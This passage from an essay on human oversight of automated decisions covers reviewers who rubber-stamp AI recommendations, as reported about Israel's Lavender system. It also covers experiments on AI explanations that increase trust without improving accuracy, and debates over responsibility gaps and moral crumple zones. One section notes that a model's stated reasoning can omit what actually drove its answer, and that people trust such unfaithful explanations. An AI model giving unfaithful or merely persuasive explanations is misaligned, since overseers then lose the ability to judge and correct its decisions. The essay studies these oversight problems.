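The best-known report of rubber-stamping comes from the war in Gaza. *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call, described an AI system that marked tens of thousands of Gazans as suspects for assassination. Abraham spoke to six Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with AI targeting systems. According to the passage excerpted in Longreads' *Lavender* (2024), the army gave officers sweeping approval early in the war to adopt the system's lists, without requiring them to check thoroughly why the system had chosen someone or to examine the raw intelligence. One source said officers would often spend about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a bombing, just long enough to make sure the person was male. They did this although the system made errors in about one case in ten.

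The Guardian's *'The Machine Did It Coldly'* drew on the testimony of the same six officers. It quotes a user of the system, perhaps the same source, as saying they spent 20 seconds on each target, handled dozens a day and had "zero added-value as a human". At that speed, 36 approvals would take 12 minutes. If one in ten of the system's selections was wrong, three or four of the 36 would be mistakes, and checking the target's sex could catch only those where the system had marked a woman.

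This check makes the account more troubling than the 20 seconds do. Horowitz and Scharre's fighter pilot may also have only seconds, but uses them to judge whether the shot is lawful. According to the account, the officers used theirs to answer a question that had almost no bearing on whether the person was a combatant. If the account is right, the army had told them they didn't need to look further, so individual laziness or misplaced trust don't fully explain what they did.

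The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) disputes much of this. In a written response to the Guardian, it denied using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one. It described the system in question as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack. IDF directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the definitions in international law, and IDF procedures require a separate assessment of the expected military advantage and harm to civilians.

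The response and the officers contradict each other about what the system does, but their other claims may be compatible. The response describes what the directives require, while the officers describe what they and their colleagues did, and staff may not follow a strict rule. The response gives no figure for how long analysts spend on a target. Outsiders have little means of settling the matter. The published accounts don't name the officers they quote, and RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, concluded that nobody can fully judge the reports unless the military opens its systems to inspection.

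### What reviewers feel

One of the officers said that everyone there had lost people in the attacks of 7 October 2023, and that the machine "did it coldly", which made it easier. The remark suggests that people who approve a machine's recommendation may feel less responsible for it than for a decision of their own. Psychologists study this along with the sense of agency, the feeling of controlling one's actions and their consequences.

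*Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) tested how the feeling changes when an AI system narrows a person's options. The 274 participants, recruited online, watched ten 40-second videos of an autonomous delivery drone in flight. In each video, the drone ran into trouble, such as bad weather or a broken camera, and a sound signalled that the participant should take over. Ten seconds later, the video stopped and six possible actions appeared. The participant had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all.

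One group of participants could choose any of the six actions. For the other three groups, a simulated AI system greyed out the actions it classed as unsafe, leaving four, two or one. In the first nine flights, the right action was always available. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that everyone experienced a failure. Participants then rated how far they agreed with statements about the crash, including "I was responsible for the crash of the drone", on a scale from 1 to 7.

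Participants who could select only one action felt less responsible than each of the groups with two, four or six actions, which did not differ significantly from one another. The effect was large, as the test statistic implies that the number of options accounted for about 36 per cent of the variation in the ranked ratings. Participants with one option also felt that they had done less to cause the crash and that they knew less about it, for which the corresponding figures are 21 and 7 per cent.

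The groups didn't differ in their views of the developer's responsibility. The paper is inconsistent about the system's responsibility. Its abstract reports no change, but its results show a small but significant difference between the group with one action and the group with six.

Accuracy in the first nine flights rose only when the system left participants a single action. The aid produced this gain, because the one available action was always right and participants could fail only by rejecting it or running out of time. More surprisingly, people with two options did no better than people with six. This is probably because the system removed the least suitable actions first, and few people would have chosen those anyway.

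Like the caseworker, the group with one action could seemingly approve or refuse a recommendation, but refusing did nothing to save the drone. Faas and colleagues call this a pseudo-choice and think it explains why people so rarely rejected every action. They report 44 such rejections in 2,800 decisions, though their figures for the four groups add up to 50. The caseworker who may refuse has a real alternative, because the household keeps its money if she rejects a stop. In that respect she is closer to the participants with two actions, who felt as responsible as those with six. The caseworker who may not refuse is in a weaker position than even the group with one action.

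The experiment has several limits, some of which Faas and colleagues acknowledge. Nobody was in danger, and the participants weren't trained to supervise drones. They had also seen nine flights in which the aid left the right action available, so the results may not carry over to a system that people know is unreliable. Each rating of responsibility came from a single ambiguous statement. "I was responsible for the crash" can mean that I caused it or that people may fairly blame me for it. The same ambiguity weakens Faas and colleagues' inference, from the ratings of the system, that participants treated the AI as a moral agent. We also say that a faulty brake was responsible for an accident, without blaming the brake.

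### Feeling responsible and being responsible

Nobody could have prevented the crash on the tenth flight. The researchers don't draw out the comparison, but participants who had six actions to choose from were as unable to save the drone as those who had one, and yet felt more responsible. Their sense of responsibility followed the number of choices on the screen rather than their power to change the outcome. They may have believed, reasonably but wrongly, that another action would have worked.

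The caseworker who clicks without judging may feel that the system stopped the payments, but that feeling doesn't excuse her either. She could have read the files and refused, and the household's complaint against her is as strong as it would be if she felt responsible. If such feelings were an excuse, an office could free its staff from responsibility by making their work seem mechanical.

People also judge poorly how much a system has influenced them. In Wilson and colleagues' experiment, participants who said that the AI's recommendations weren't important to them changed their choices by only 4 per cent on average when the extreme bias matched racial stereotypes, but by 49 per cent when it ran against them. Participants who rated the recommendations as poor also followed them in some conditions. These analyses were exploratory, but they are a reason for caution when a reviewer says that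 she makes up her own mind.

There is little evidence that a stronger feeling of responsibility makes people more careful. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* reports research on people's willingness to take back control of a self-driving car. Respondents generally accepted that they were responsible when using one. But the more they trusted the car, the less likely they were to stay aware of the situation, and their sense of agency had no significant influence on whether they intended to take over in an emergency. These were stated intentions, which may differ from what people do at the wheel.

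Felt responsibility is more useful as a sign of how a reviewer sees her position. If caseworkers say they don't feel responsible for the decisions they approve, their managers should find out whether they believe they can't refuse, and whether that belief is correct. It is much easier to get staff to say they feel responsible than to give them more control over decisions. Faas and colleagues warn that designers may be tempted to offer pseudo-choices, which leave people with options on the screen but no way to prevent a bad outcome. For example, an office could add a button marked "refer for further review" and send the referred cases straight back to the system. Until the caseworkers found out, they might well feel more responsible, even though they had no more power over the payments than before.

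## What must a person understand before approving?

A caseworker who can refuse a recommendation also has to know when to refuse it. To judge this, she needs to understand the case, the reasons for the recommendation, the system's limits and the consequences of approving. She can understand any one of these without understanding the others.

### The case, the reasons, the limits and the consequences

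Suppose the system recommends stopping a family's payments because £2,400 reached its bank account in March. The money was an insurance payout for damage from a kitchen fire. Under the office's rules, compensation for damaged property isn't income, so the family is still entitled to its payments.

If the caseworker visited the family last month, she may understand their case, including the fire and the insurer's payment. But she may not know how the rules treat insurance money, how often the system mistakes a one-time payment for monthly income, or how soon a stop takes effect.

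If she used to write the office's rules, she understands the reasons. She can explain that income above the limit counts in favour of a stop and that compensation doesn't count as income. But until she opens the file, she can't tell whether the £2,400 was wages or compensation.

An approver who helped test the system knows its limits and double-checks any recommendation that depends on a single large sum. Knowing those limits gives her a reason to open the file, but it doesn't tell her what the sum in this case was or how the rules apply to it.

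If she used to hear appeals, she knows that an appeal takes weeks and that families fall behind with the rent while they wait. She still can't tell from that whether this stop is correct.

The consequences can still change what she ought to do when everything else stays the same. Let p be the probability that the family isn't entitled to the money, S the harm done by a wrong stop and C the harm done by a wrong continuation. The expected harm is (1 − p)S if she stops the payments and pC if she continues them, so stopping is better only if

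p > S / (S + C)

If wrongly stopping the payments is as bad as wrongly continuing them, she should stop them once p passes 50 per cent. If it does four times as much harm, she should wait until p passes 80 per cent. At 72 per cent, she should therefore stop the payments in the first case and continue them in the second. A rule may set the threshold for her, but whoever wrote the rule needed to understand the consequences.

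Reviewers may know the facts of a case but not the reasons. Beck and colleagues' crowdworkers, for example, missed most of the errors that depended on the rules. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) lists knowledge of a system's limits as a separate requirement, along with being able to observe the system, control it and intervene in time. The report draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory where people supervise AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves.

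A reviewer's understanding also depends on what her screen shows. Someone who approves a high-level plan can't catch a mistake in a detail, as *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out, while someone who sees every step may miss the one that matters among hundreds. If the caseworker's screen shows only "income above limit", she won't learn about the fire, however carefully she reads the screen.

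### Knowing that and understanding why

Suppose a supervisor tells the caseworker that stopping this family's payments would be wrong because the money was compensation. Because the supervisor is reliable, the caseworker now knows that stopping them would be wrong, and she can repeat the reason. The next file contains a tax refund. If she has no idea whether the same reason applies, she knew the answer in the first case without really understanding it.

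The philosopher Alison Hills, in work published since 2009, describes understanding why something is right or wrong as a set of abilities. Someone who has them can follow another person's explanation and give one in her own words. She can work out the conclusion from the reasons and the reasons from the conclusion, and can do the same in a similar case, such as the tax refund. People have these abilities to different degrees, so understanding also comes in degrees.

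In *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, Paulina Sliwa argues that moral understanding is simply the ability to know right from wrong, and that Hills's list is too narrow because it leaves out what people learn from their own experience. A caseworker who once lost benefits through an official's mistake might recognise at once that stopping someone's benefits is unfair but struggle to explain why. On Sliwa's view, she may still understand the case very well.

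For a reviewer, though, the ability to give reasons matters even if Sliwa is right about moral understanding in general. The family can demand an account of the decision, and a correct feeling that something is unfair doesn't provide one. But an office that tests its caseworkers only by their explanations could lose some of the caseworkers with the best judgment, so it should also assess how well they decide.

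The dispute between Hills and Sliwa bears on what a machine's explanation can achieve. In *Moral testimony* (2019), Hills distinguishes transmission, in which the learner accepts a teacher's conclusion second-hand, from propagation, in which the learner comes to know it first-hand. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* argues that being told something can produce moral understanding if the hearer does part of the thinking herself. On that argument, what the caseworker does with an explanation matters more than whether it comes from a supervisor or a system. After reading "the money is compensation, so it isn't income", she could ask herself what makes compensation different, or she could click to approve without asking.

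Even a caseworker who understands why a stop would be wrong may not know whether to refuse the recommendation, ask the family for the insurer's letter or warn her manager that the system is misreading insurance payments. Dishaw (2024) argues in *The Object of Moral Understanding* that people can grasp why an act is wrong without grasping how that bears on what to do.

### Questions that test understanding

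If understanding consists at least partly of abilities, an office can test it by asking the caseworker to use them. Here are four questions the office could ask about the family with the kitchen fire.

| Question | A good answer |
|---|---|
| What would the system recommend if the £2,400 had been a month's wages? | It would still recommend a stop, and this time it would be right. |
| What is the strongest reason against a stop? | The insurer's letter says the money was for fire damage, and the rules don't count that as income. |
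| In what kind of case should you not trust the system? | When a large sum appears only once, because it tends to treat the sum as monthly. |
| How would you explain a stop to the family? | I couldn't justify one, because they could show me the letter. |

The first question is hard because answering it requires predicting both what the system would recommend and what the right decision would be. A caseworker who knows only the rules can predict the right decision, and someone who has watched the system for months may be able to predict its recommendation. A reviewer needs both abilities because she should reject a recommendation exactly when it differs from the right decision.

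None of the questions is directly about the consequences, but the last one would be if she also had to tell the family when the money will stop, how to appeal and what to live on until then.

People can memorize good answers, so the office would have to change the facts from one test to the next. It should also test her before she sees the system's explanation, or she may only repeat it. Testing her on every case would be impractical. At two minutes a case, 100 cases would take 200 of the 480 minutes in her day, while five cases chosen at random would take ten minutes. She wouldn't know in advance which five, so she would have some reason to read all the files.

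### Do explanations from AI systems help?

Many designers hope that a system can give people the understanding they need by explaining its recommendations. The European Union's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) examines the assumption that explainable AI improves human oversight. Explanations that produce understanding should lead people to accept more of the correct recommendations and fewer of the wrong ones, whereas explanations that merely persuade should lead them to accept more of both.

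In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues tested this with 320 people recruited online. Each participant read a short table of facts about each of 20 real people and predicted either whether a student would pass a course or whether an adult earned more than a certain amount. All participants saw predictions by the language model GPT-4o, which was right in roughly 67 to 76 per cent of cases. Some saw only the predictions, and others also saw explanations in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

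The explanations made no detectable difference to accuracy, but people who read them followed the AI more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong. An exploratory analysis suggested that the more persuasive explanations may have made people worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones. Participants learned after every decision whether they were correct, so a lack of feedback can't explain these results.

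Other experiments have found that explanations helped slightly, but only when the advice was right. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the acceptance of correct advice from 69.9 to 74.6 per cent. When the advice was wrong, participants correctly went against it in 40.0 per cent of decisions without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants did slightly better overall with explanations, but the paper warns against concluding that explanations helped them tell good advice from bad.

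This pattern is older than language models. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) cites a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people agree with an AI more often, whether or not it was correct. To find out whether the kind of explanation matters, Palod and colleagues asked high school graduates to judge a language model's answers to problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The graduates knew enough mathematics and science to engage with an explanation, but the problems were too hard for most of them to solve.

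Each participant saw four correct answers and four wrong ones. One group saw only the answers. Another also saw the model's reasoning trace, the text it generates before it answers, and a third saw a summary of that text. A fourth group saw an argument for the answer, and a fifth saw arguments for and against it. The table gives the results. Its figures for rejected answers are calculated from the other two columns.

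| Shown with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 47% | 54% |
| Reasoning trace | 76% | 45% | 60% |
| Summary of the trace | 65% | 48% | 56% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 42% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 53% | 60% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that only the arguments on both sides really helped people to tell correct answers from wrong ones. Their figures support the weaker claim that people who saw both sides rejected the most wrong answers. Those who saw the reasoning trace were right just as often overall. "False trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was highest among people who saw no explanation, at 47 per cent, although the paper claims that traces and one-sided arguments increased it. With 25 people in each group, differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

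Reading both sides may still help, because it gives people something to weigh. If the caseworker's screen showed the strongest reason against a stop as well as the reasons for it, she might think to look for the insurer's letter. But she could then answer the second test question without reading the file, so the office would have to ask her a different one.

The best results for explanations come from logic questions. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) used questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, to compare four kinds of support. People who read a language model's explanations agreed with 89.2 per cent of its correct answers but recovered from less than half (47.5 per cent) of its wrong ones. Both figures were the highest among the four kinds of support.

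The results of these experiments may differ largely because an explanation helps when it gives people something they can check, which depends partly on the task. A logic question contains everything needed to answer it, so a careful reader can compare each step of the explanation with the text. An expert could also have checked the answers to the exam problems in Palod and colleagues' experiment, but the researchers had chosen people who couldn't. And nobody can tell from a table of facts about a student whether that student passed, even with a good explanation.

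Access to the evidence may therefore matter more than a better explanation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) gave 208 crowdworkers a fact-checking task with different combinations of explanations and evidence. Those who said they relied heavily on the AI tended to use its explanations, while those who said they relied on it less tended to use the evidence. The experiment doesn't show whether either habit caused the other. But Palod and colleagues describe a study by Kim and colleagues in which explanations made people rely more on a language model's answers, right or wrong, while sources reduced their reliance on wrong ones. For the caseworker, a link to the insurer's letter might be more useful than another paragraph about the family's income.

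An explanation can also misstate how the system reached its answer. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) notes that a model's stated reasoning can leave out the features that drove the answer. Readers may not notice. Palod and colleagues describe a study by Sharma and colleagues in which people who saw a single explanation trusted it as much when it was unfaithful as when it was genuine. A caseworker may therefore understand every sentence of an explanation and still be wrong about how the system works.

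### Feeling that one understands

Explanations can make people feel that they understand more, and this feeling is easier to measure than actual understanding. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) tested text in which a language model described charts of how other AI systems had reached their results. The text raised people's ratings of their own understanding by 0.35 points on a five-point scale and their trust by 0.26 points. The analysis suggests that trust rose because people felt they understood. Since people rated their own understanding and were not tested on it, they may have trusted the systems more without understanding them any better.

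Professionals may also treat an explanation mainly as reassurance. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) evaluated a tool for nurse scheduling. Users welcomed the explanations and looked at them, but they accepted no more or less of the advice and felt no more confident in their decisions. The paper concludes that the explanations served as reassurance rather than as evidence to evaluate.

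Better displays don't necessarily make people better at judging an AI agent's work. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people who checked the work of AI agents. With a detailed log of the agent's steps, people missed small errors that had large effects. The researchers then designed a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People who used it found errors faster and felt more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate.

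In a 2024 article in *Nature*, the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett warned of something similar in science. They argued that researchers who use AI tools may have illusions of understanding, believing they understand more than they do. One such illusion is thinking they have considered every possible explanation when they have considered only those the tool can handle. The caseworker would make this mistake if the system listed three reasons for a stop and she weighed all three carefully without asking whether the file contained something the system couldn't read.

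People who feel they understand something are sometimes right. In the experiment with logic questions, people who read the language model's explanations rated their own understanding highest and also did best. But a manager can't tell from ratings alone whether her caseworkers' feeling of understanding is accurate, as it was in that experiment, or mistaken, as it was with the agents' display. To find out, she would have to ask them to predict, explain or object to something.

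### When the system is better than its reviewer

Chess players trust top engines even though, as Asimov Press' *The Legibility Problem* describes, these engines often play too far beyond human ability for people to fully understand. The article also raises the question of whether scientists will give AI systems the same authority. If a system really is much better than the person who reviews it, her understanding might seem unnecessary, or even a source of mistakes.

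A calculation shows how strong this objection is. Suppose the system is right in 98 per cent of cases and the caseworker, working alone, in 90 per cent, and that their mistakes are unrelated. In every 1,000 cases, they will disagree on average in 116. The system will be right in 98 of these and the caseworker in 18, so when they disagree, the system is right about 84 per cent of the time. If she overrode it whenever she disagreed, the office's accuracy would fall from 98 to 90 per cent.

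The answer changes if she knows where the system is weak. Suppose the system is right only half the time on files that contain a single large sum, while she is still right 90 per cent of the time. When they disagree about such a file, she is right nine times out of ten. The better the system is on average, the more her contribution depends on understanding its limits.

Those limits are hard to learn from daily work. If the system makes two mistakes in 100 cases, she sees about two a day and may recognise neither. The office could collect the decisions that families successfully appealed and show her what they have in common. She also has to stay skilled enough to decide correctly when the system is wrong. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) argues that the faster systems overtake their supervisors, the faster the supervisors lose hands-on familiarity with the task.

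*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) considers a more extreme case, a superintelligent system whose reasoning people couldn't follow even with full access to it. It contrasts this with a judge's 200-page opinion, which is hard to read but understandable to a sufficiently diligent citizen. A reviewer of the superintelligent system could still know its record and perhaps the consequences of its decisions, but she couldn't understand its reasons.

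How much that matters depends on what makes a decision correct. A chess move is good if it helps to win the game, even if nobody can say why. But a stop is correct only if the family's circumstances and the rules support it, and people wrote those rules for other people to apply. So a stop that nobody can justify under the rules may simply be a mistake, and the family has good reason to treat it as one until somebody explains it. Medicine is closer to chess, because a treatment can work for reasons no doctor knows. That doesn't settle whether a doctor who defers to the system is still making her own decision.

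### Checking an answer without following how the system reached it

In a 2026 article in *AI and Ethics*, Zhu, Lu and Ding propose a way for people to oversee systems whose inner workings they can't follow. They give the AI system "operative agency", which is control over carrying out the task, and leave people "evaluative agency", the ability to verify the result, steer the system or replace it. They argue that an explanation used for this purpose has to match criteria that people have set out independently and make sense to human experts, but doesn't have to show what happened inside the system.

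Checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. It takes a while to find by hand which two numbers multiply to 8,633, but only a moment to confirm that 89 times 97 does. Zhu and colleagues want designers to use this difference so that reviewers can check and contest a result without redoing the whole task.

Some of the work in a benefits office fits this description. If the system lists a £2,400 payment on 14 March and the bank statement page that shows it, the caseworker can confirm the payment in seconds. She can check a sum with a calculator. A nurse manager can also confirm fairly quickly that a proposed rota gives nobody two shifts at once, although drawing it up might have taken her a day.

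But she can't confirm as quickly that it is the best possible rota, because she would have to compare it with others. Claims that something is absent are also hard to check. A single payment is enough to confirm that a family has undeclared income, but the caseworker has to read every page to confirm that it has none. Most recommendations to stop a payment include such a claim, because they assume that no exception applies. In the kitchen fire case, the system gave the right figure and cited the bank statement accurately, but it left out the exception for compensation. Only someone who knew about that exception would have thought to look for the insurer's letter.

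Checking an answer may be no easier than working it out when the criterion calls for judgement. Suppose the rules treat two people differently if they live together as a couple. The system can quote the rule and list the evidence, such as a shared address and separate bank accounts, but the caseworker has to weigh the same evidence herself to check its conclusion. Predictions are even harder to check. If the system recommends extra help because a family is likely to lose its home, nothing she can look up today will show whether the prediction is correct.

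Zhu and colleagues claim that agreement with outside criteria is enough for meaningful oversight, and often better than an explanation of how the system works internally. This is largely convincing for a single decision. If a stop is correct under the rules and the caseworker has checked the facts and the possible exceptions, the family can't object that the system reached it in a strange way.

How the system reaches its decisions matters more over many cases. A caseworker who checks one household at a time can't see that the system examines families from one district more strictly than others, even if every stop is correct under the rules. Nor can she tell from these checks which kinds of case the system will get wrong next month. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* proposes testing records of a system's reasoning by changing something and comparing the results, since reading a record can't show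 whether it is true. Someone with access to the system could change only the postcode in a few hundred old files and run them again. The caseworker can't run this test from her screen, however well she understands the family's case.

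## When is the reviewer responsible, and when only blamed?

Suppose the caseworker approves the stop in the kitchen fire case, and the family falls two months behind on rent before it wins an appeal. A reporter asks who was responsible. The office gives the caseworker's name, because the log shows that she approved the stop.

Devitt (2022), who writes about harm to civilians when soldiers work with AI systems, separates causal, role, legal and moral responsibility. The caseworker has some causal responsibility, because her click helped to bring about the stop. So do the manager who bought the system and the insurer that paid the £2,400, though nobody would blame the insurer. Role responsibility is a duty that comes with a job. Checking stops is the caseworker's duty, but it passes to a colleague when he covers for her. Legal responsibility is liability under the law. It may lie with the office,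 which might have to pay the arrears even if none of its staff did anything wrong.

None of these settles whether she is morally responsible. Even if she is, she may be answerable to the family without deserving blame, since before anyone knows whether she was careless, they may reasonably ask why she approved the stop.

US regulations make pilots responsible for an aircraft even while software controls almost everything it does, according to Slate's *Why do blame humans when automation fails?* (2016). There is a case for this rule, since passengers want someone in the cockpit to have the duty of watching. But the rule doesn't establish whether a particular pilot could have prevented a particular crash.

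### Power, knowledge and self-control

Philosophers usually set three conditions for moral responsibility, which *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (Beckers, 2023) describes as control over the action, a causal link from the action to the outcome, and awareness of the action's possible consequences. If someone switches on the light in a hotel room and causes a short circuit, she isn't responsible for it, because she couldn't have known it would happen. For Beckers, a person must be responsible for an outcome to deserve blame or praise for it, but can be responsible without deserving either.

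Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, adapt these conditions to people who supervise AI systems. They start from the purpose of supervision, which they take to be reducing risk, and ask what a person needs in order to do that:

- **Causal power:** she can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects.
- **Epistemic access:** she knows enough about her situation, including which risks exist and what she could do about them.
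- **Self-control:** she can decide on any course of action open to her and carry it out.
- **Fitting intentions:** she wants to do the job properly.

In their view, the first three are enough to make her morally responsible, but she needs all four to be effective. They give the example of a racist who supervises a university admissions system and overrides it whenever it ranks people of colour highly. He has power, knowledge and self-control, so he is fully responsible, but his supervision makes things worse.

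| | Clicks without judging | Judges, but may not refuse | Judges and may refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal power over the stop | Yes | No | Yes |
| Epistemic access | Disputed | Yes | Yes |
| Self-control | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| Fitting intentions | Doubtful | Yes | Yes |

The "probably" is needed because tedium can partly excuse a lapse in attention. Sterz and colleagues imagine someone who supervises a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind would wander, which they count as a loss of self-control. If nobody could concentrate on the hundredth file of the day, the caseworker has some excuse for a lapse on that file, but little for one on the first.

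The caseworker who may not refuse has at most what Sterz and colleagues call "pseudo-options", which resemble the pseudo-choices in the drone experiment. Examples are a broken stop button and an objection that nobody takes into account. But an unattractive option is still a real one, such as pressing a working stop button that would halt a whole production line.

But her excuse is only partial, because Sterz and colleagues count power over a system's effects as well as power over the system. She can't prevent the stop, but perhaps she can ring the family, tell them to send the insurer's letter with an appeal, and warn her manager about the mistake. If she does nothing, she may be responsible for the extra weeks the stop lasts, though not for the stop itself.

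The caseworker's motive matters too. Beckers discusses two snipers who shoot a victim through the heart at the same moment. Neither could have prevented the death, since the other's shot would have killed the victim anyway, yet each is clearly responsible for it. Suppose the caseworker dislikes the family and would have approved the stop even if she had been free to refuse. It would be odd for her to plead that she had no choice, because that was not why she approved it. So lacking the power to refuse excuses a reviewer best when she would have refused if she could.

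### Ignorance she could have avoided

The caseworker who clicks without judging is a problem for Sterz and colleagues' definition. It requires "sufficient knowledge" of the situation, and she has hardly any because she didn't open the file. Taken literally, the definition would free her from responsibility, and reviewers would be safer from blame the less they read.

Devitt's version avoids this. She writes that someone who lacked the relevant information can't be blameworthy unless her own actions kept her from having it. Philosophers call such ignorance culpable. In a 1983 article, Holly Smith described a doctor who hasn't kept up with the medical journals and harms a premature baby with a treatment that recent research had shown to be dangerous. He doesn't know he is doing harm, but he ought to. His earlier failure to read and the later treatment are separate acts to assess. In the benefits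 office, the failure to get the information and the decision that follows may be only a few seconds apart.

Devitt also distinguishes recklessness from negligence. A caseworker who knows that the system often misreads single large payments and still clicks to approve is reckless, because she can foresee the harm and does nothing to prevent it. One who has never considered that a stop could be wrong is negligent.

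Whether a reviewer's ignorance is culpable depends on whether she had the opportunity to look, a reason to look and enough time. Suppose a proper check takes 12 minutes, so that in eight hours she can check 40 of her 100 files. She could have checked any one of the other 60, but not all of them. If she checks 40, chooses them sensibly and tells her manager that nobody has checked the rest, he is mostly responsible for her ignorance about those 60. If she checks none, the workload excuses her less, because checking 40 would have given her a chance of reaching the kitchen fire file, though no guarantee.

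The philosopher Gideon Rosen argues that people are to blame for their ignorance much less often than we think. In his view, a person is to blame for acting in ignorance only if she is to blame for being ignorant, and she is to blame for being ignorant only if she earlier knowingly did something wrong. Perhaps the caseworker didn't read the file because a trainer had told her that the system was nearly always right. Perhaps the trainer believed the supplier, and the supplier relied on an honest but inadequate test. We could follow the chain back a long way without finding anyone who knew they were doing wrong.

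Many philosophers reject the last step. A person can be at fault for caring too little, even if she never thinks she is doing wrong. The caseworker knows that a stop takes away a family's income, which gives her a reason to open the file whatever the trainer said about the average case. Rosen's argument is stronger when the reviewer had no such reason, for example if the office had assured her that a second team checked every stop.

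### Nobody to blame, or the wrong person

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias described the "responsibility gap". When a machine learns from experience, its makers and users may be unable to predict or control what it does. If responsibility requires foresight and control, no person is responsible when such a machine does harm. The machine isn't a convincing candidate for responsibility either. *Responsibility gaps and the reactive attitudes*, an article on blame and similar reactions to AI systems, defends an "objective attitude" towards these systems, which means treating them as things to manage rather than resent.

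A person who approves a decision may have had little control over it, so putting her in the loop doesn't necessarily close the responsibility gap. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) describes how responsibility can end up with someone who had only limited control over an automated system. Whereas a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash, a moral crumple zone protects the technology by putting the blame on the nearest operator. A column in The Observer applies the term to the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the pilots of an Air France aircraft and the safety driver in an Uber test car.

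*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) gives the timing of the 2018 Uber accident that killed a pedestrian. The car had been driving itself for 19 minutes. It detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the collision, then misclassified the person for 4.1 seconds, including as a vehicle and a bicycle. It first warned the woman at the wheel 0.2 seconds before impact, roughly a human reaction time. She alone faced criminal liability, although investigators had found serious faults in Uber's safety culture.

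She may have deserved some blame despite the late warning. Her job was to watch the road, and she had been looking down for about six seconds, allegedly at her phone. Had she been watching, she might have seen the pedestrian in time. The case is a moral crumple zone because she bore all the criminal liability, even though the company had designed a job in which a person had to stay alert for long periods with nothing to do.

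In a responsibility gap, the family has nobody it can fairly blame. A moral crumple zone is the opposite failure, in which the family has somebody to blame, but she is the wrong person or not the only one responsible. An office can create a crumple zone while trying to close a gap, because the easiest way to make sure somebody is responsible is to require a signature.

Devitt expects armed forces to face the same temptation. She distinguishes soldiers who commit crimes ("bad apples") from well-meaning soldiers whose institutions put them in situations where they can't decide well ("cooked apples"). She argues that after an incident, society will probably punish the operators, while the people who built and deployed the system will hardly have to account for it.

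### Is there really a gap?

Some philosophers doubt that AI creates a new problem. Daniel Tigard denies that technology opens a responsibility gap. He describes moral responsibility as a flexible practice that can adapt to new kinds of machines, as it has to other changes. Oimann and Tollon (2025), in *Responsibility gaps and technology*, attribute the problem to how we think about responsibility rather than to any advanced technology. Llorca Albareda (2025), in *Uncovering the gap*, argues that the gap is one of two familiar puzzles: how to divide responsibility when many people contribute to an outcome, or whether groups can be responsible as groups.

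The benefits office example partly supports these sceptics. If a family loses its payments because the caseworker isn't allowed to refuse, her manager is an obvious person to blame. If the system misreads insurance payments and nobody tested it for that, somebody should have. A responsibility gap requires a mistake that no reasonable test or check would have caught. Such mistakes surely happen, but they also happened in offices that used only paper files.

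Peter Königs challenges those who worry about responsibility gaps to state more precisely when they occur and to explain why they are bad. An office can discourage careless purchases by making the buyer pay for mistakes, without deciding whether he is morally responsible for them. This answers the worry that people will take less care if nobody can be blamed, but it may not satisfy the family, who might want more than their money back.

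John Danaher goes further and argues that we should welcome some responsibility gaps. Some moral choices are tragic because every option wrongs someone or sacrifices something important, and the person who chooses has to live with it. Suppose the office has one emergency grant left and two families with equally strong claims. Whichever family the caseworker chooses, she may feel guilty about the other. Letting a machine choose would spare her that burden, but only if people didn't hold her responsible for the result.

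This argument is reasonable for tragic choices, but few approvals involve them. The kitchen fire case had a correct answer, and the family's complaint is that nobody found it. An office using Danaher's argument would also have to show that it had no better option. If its managers could have paid for a second grant, they might be using the machine to avoid responsibility for not doing so.

### Owing an answer without being at fault

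Maximilian Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), rejects the gap for the opposite reason. He argues that when AI systems do harm, many people are responsible. By responsibility he means strict moral answerability. He thinks a person has it if she caused a harm and had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind. "Strict" means she needn't have done anything wrong.

Kiener's main example, from the philosopher Bernard Williams, is a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Kiener assumes that the driver took every reasonable care and couldn't have foreseen the accident. Even so, it would be callous of the driver to tell the parents that it was bad luck and had nothing to do with him. They may demand that he explain what happened and assure them that he was careful, and he owes them that answer. It can be short, and sometimes an acknowledgement or an apology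 is enough.

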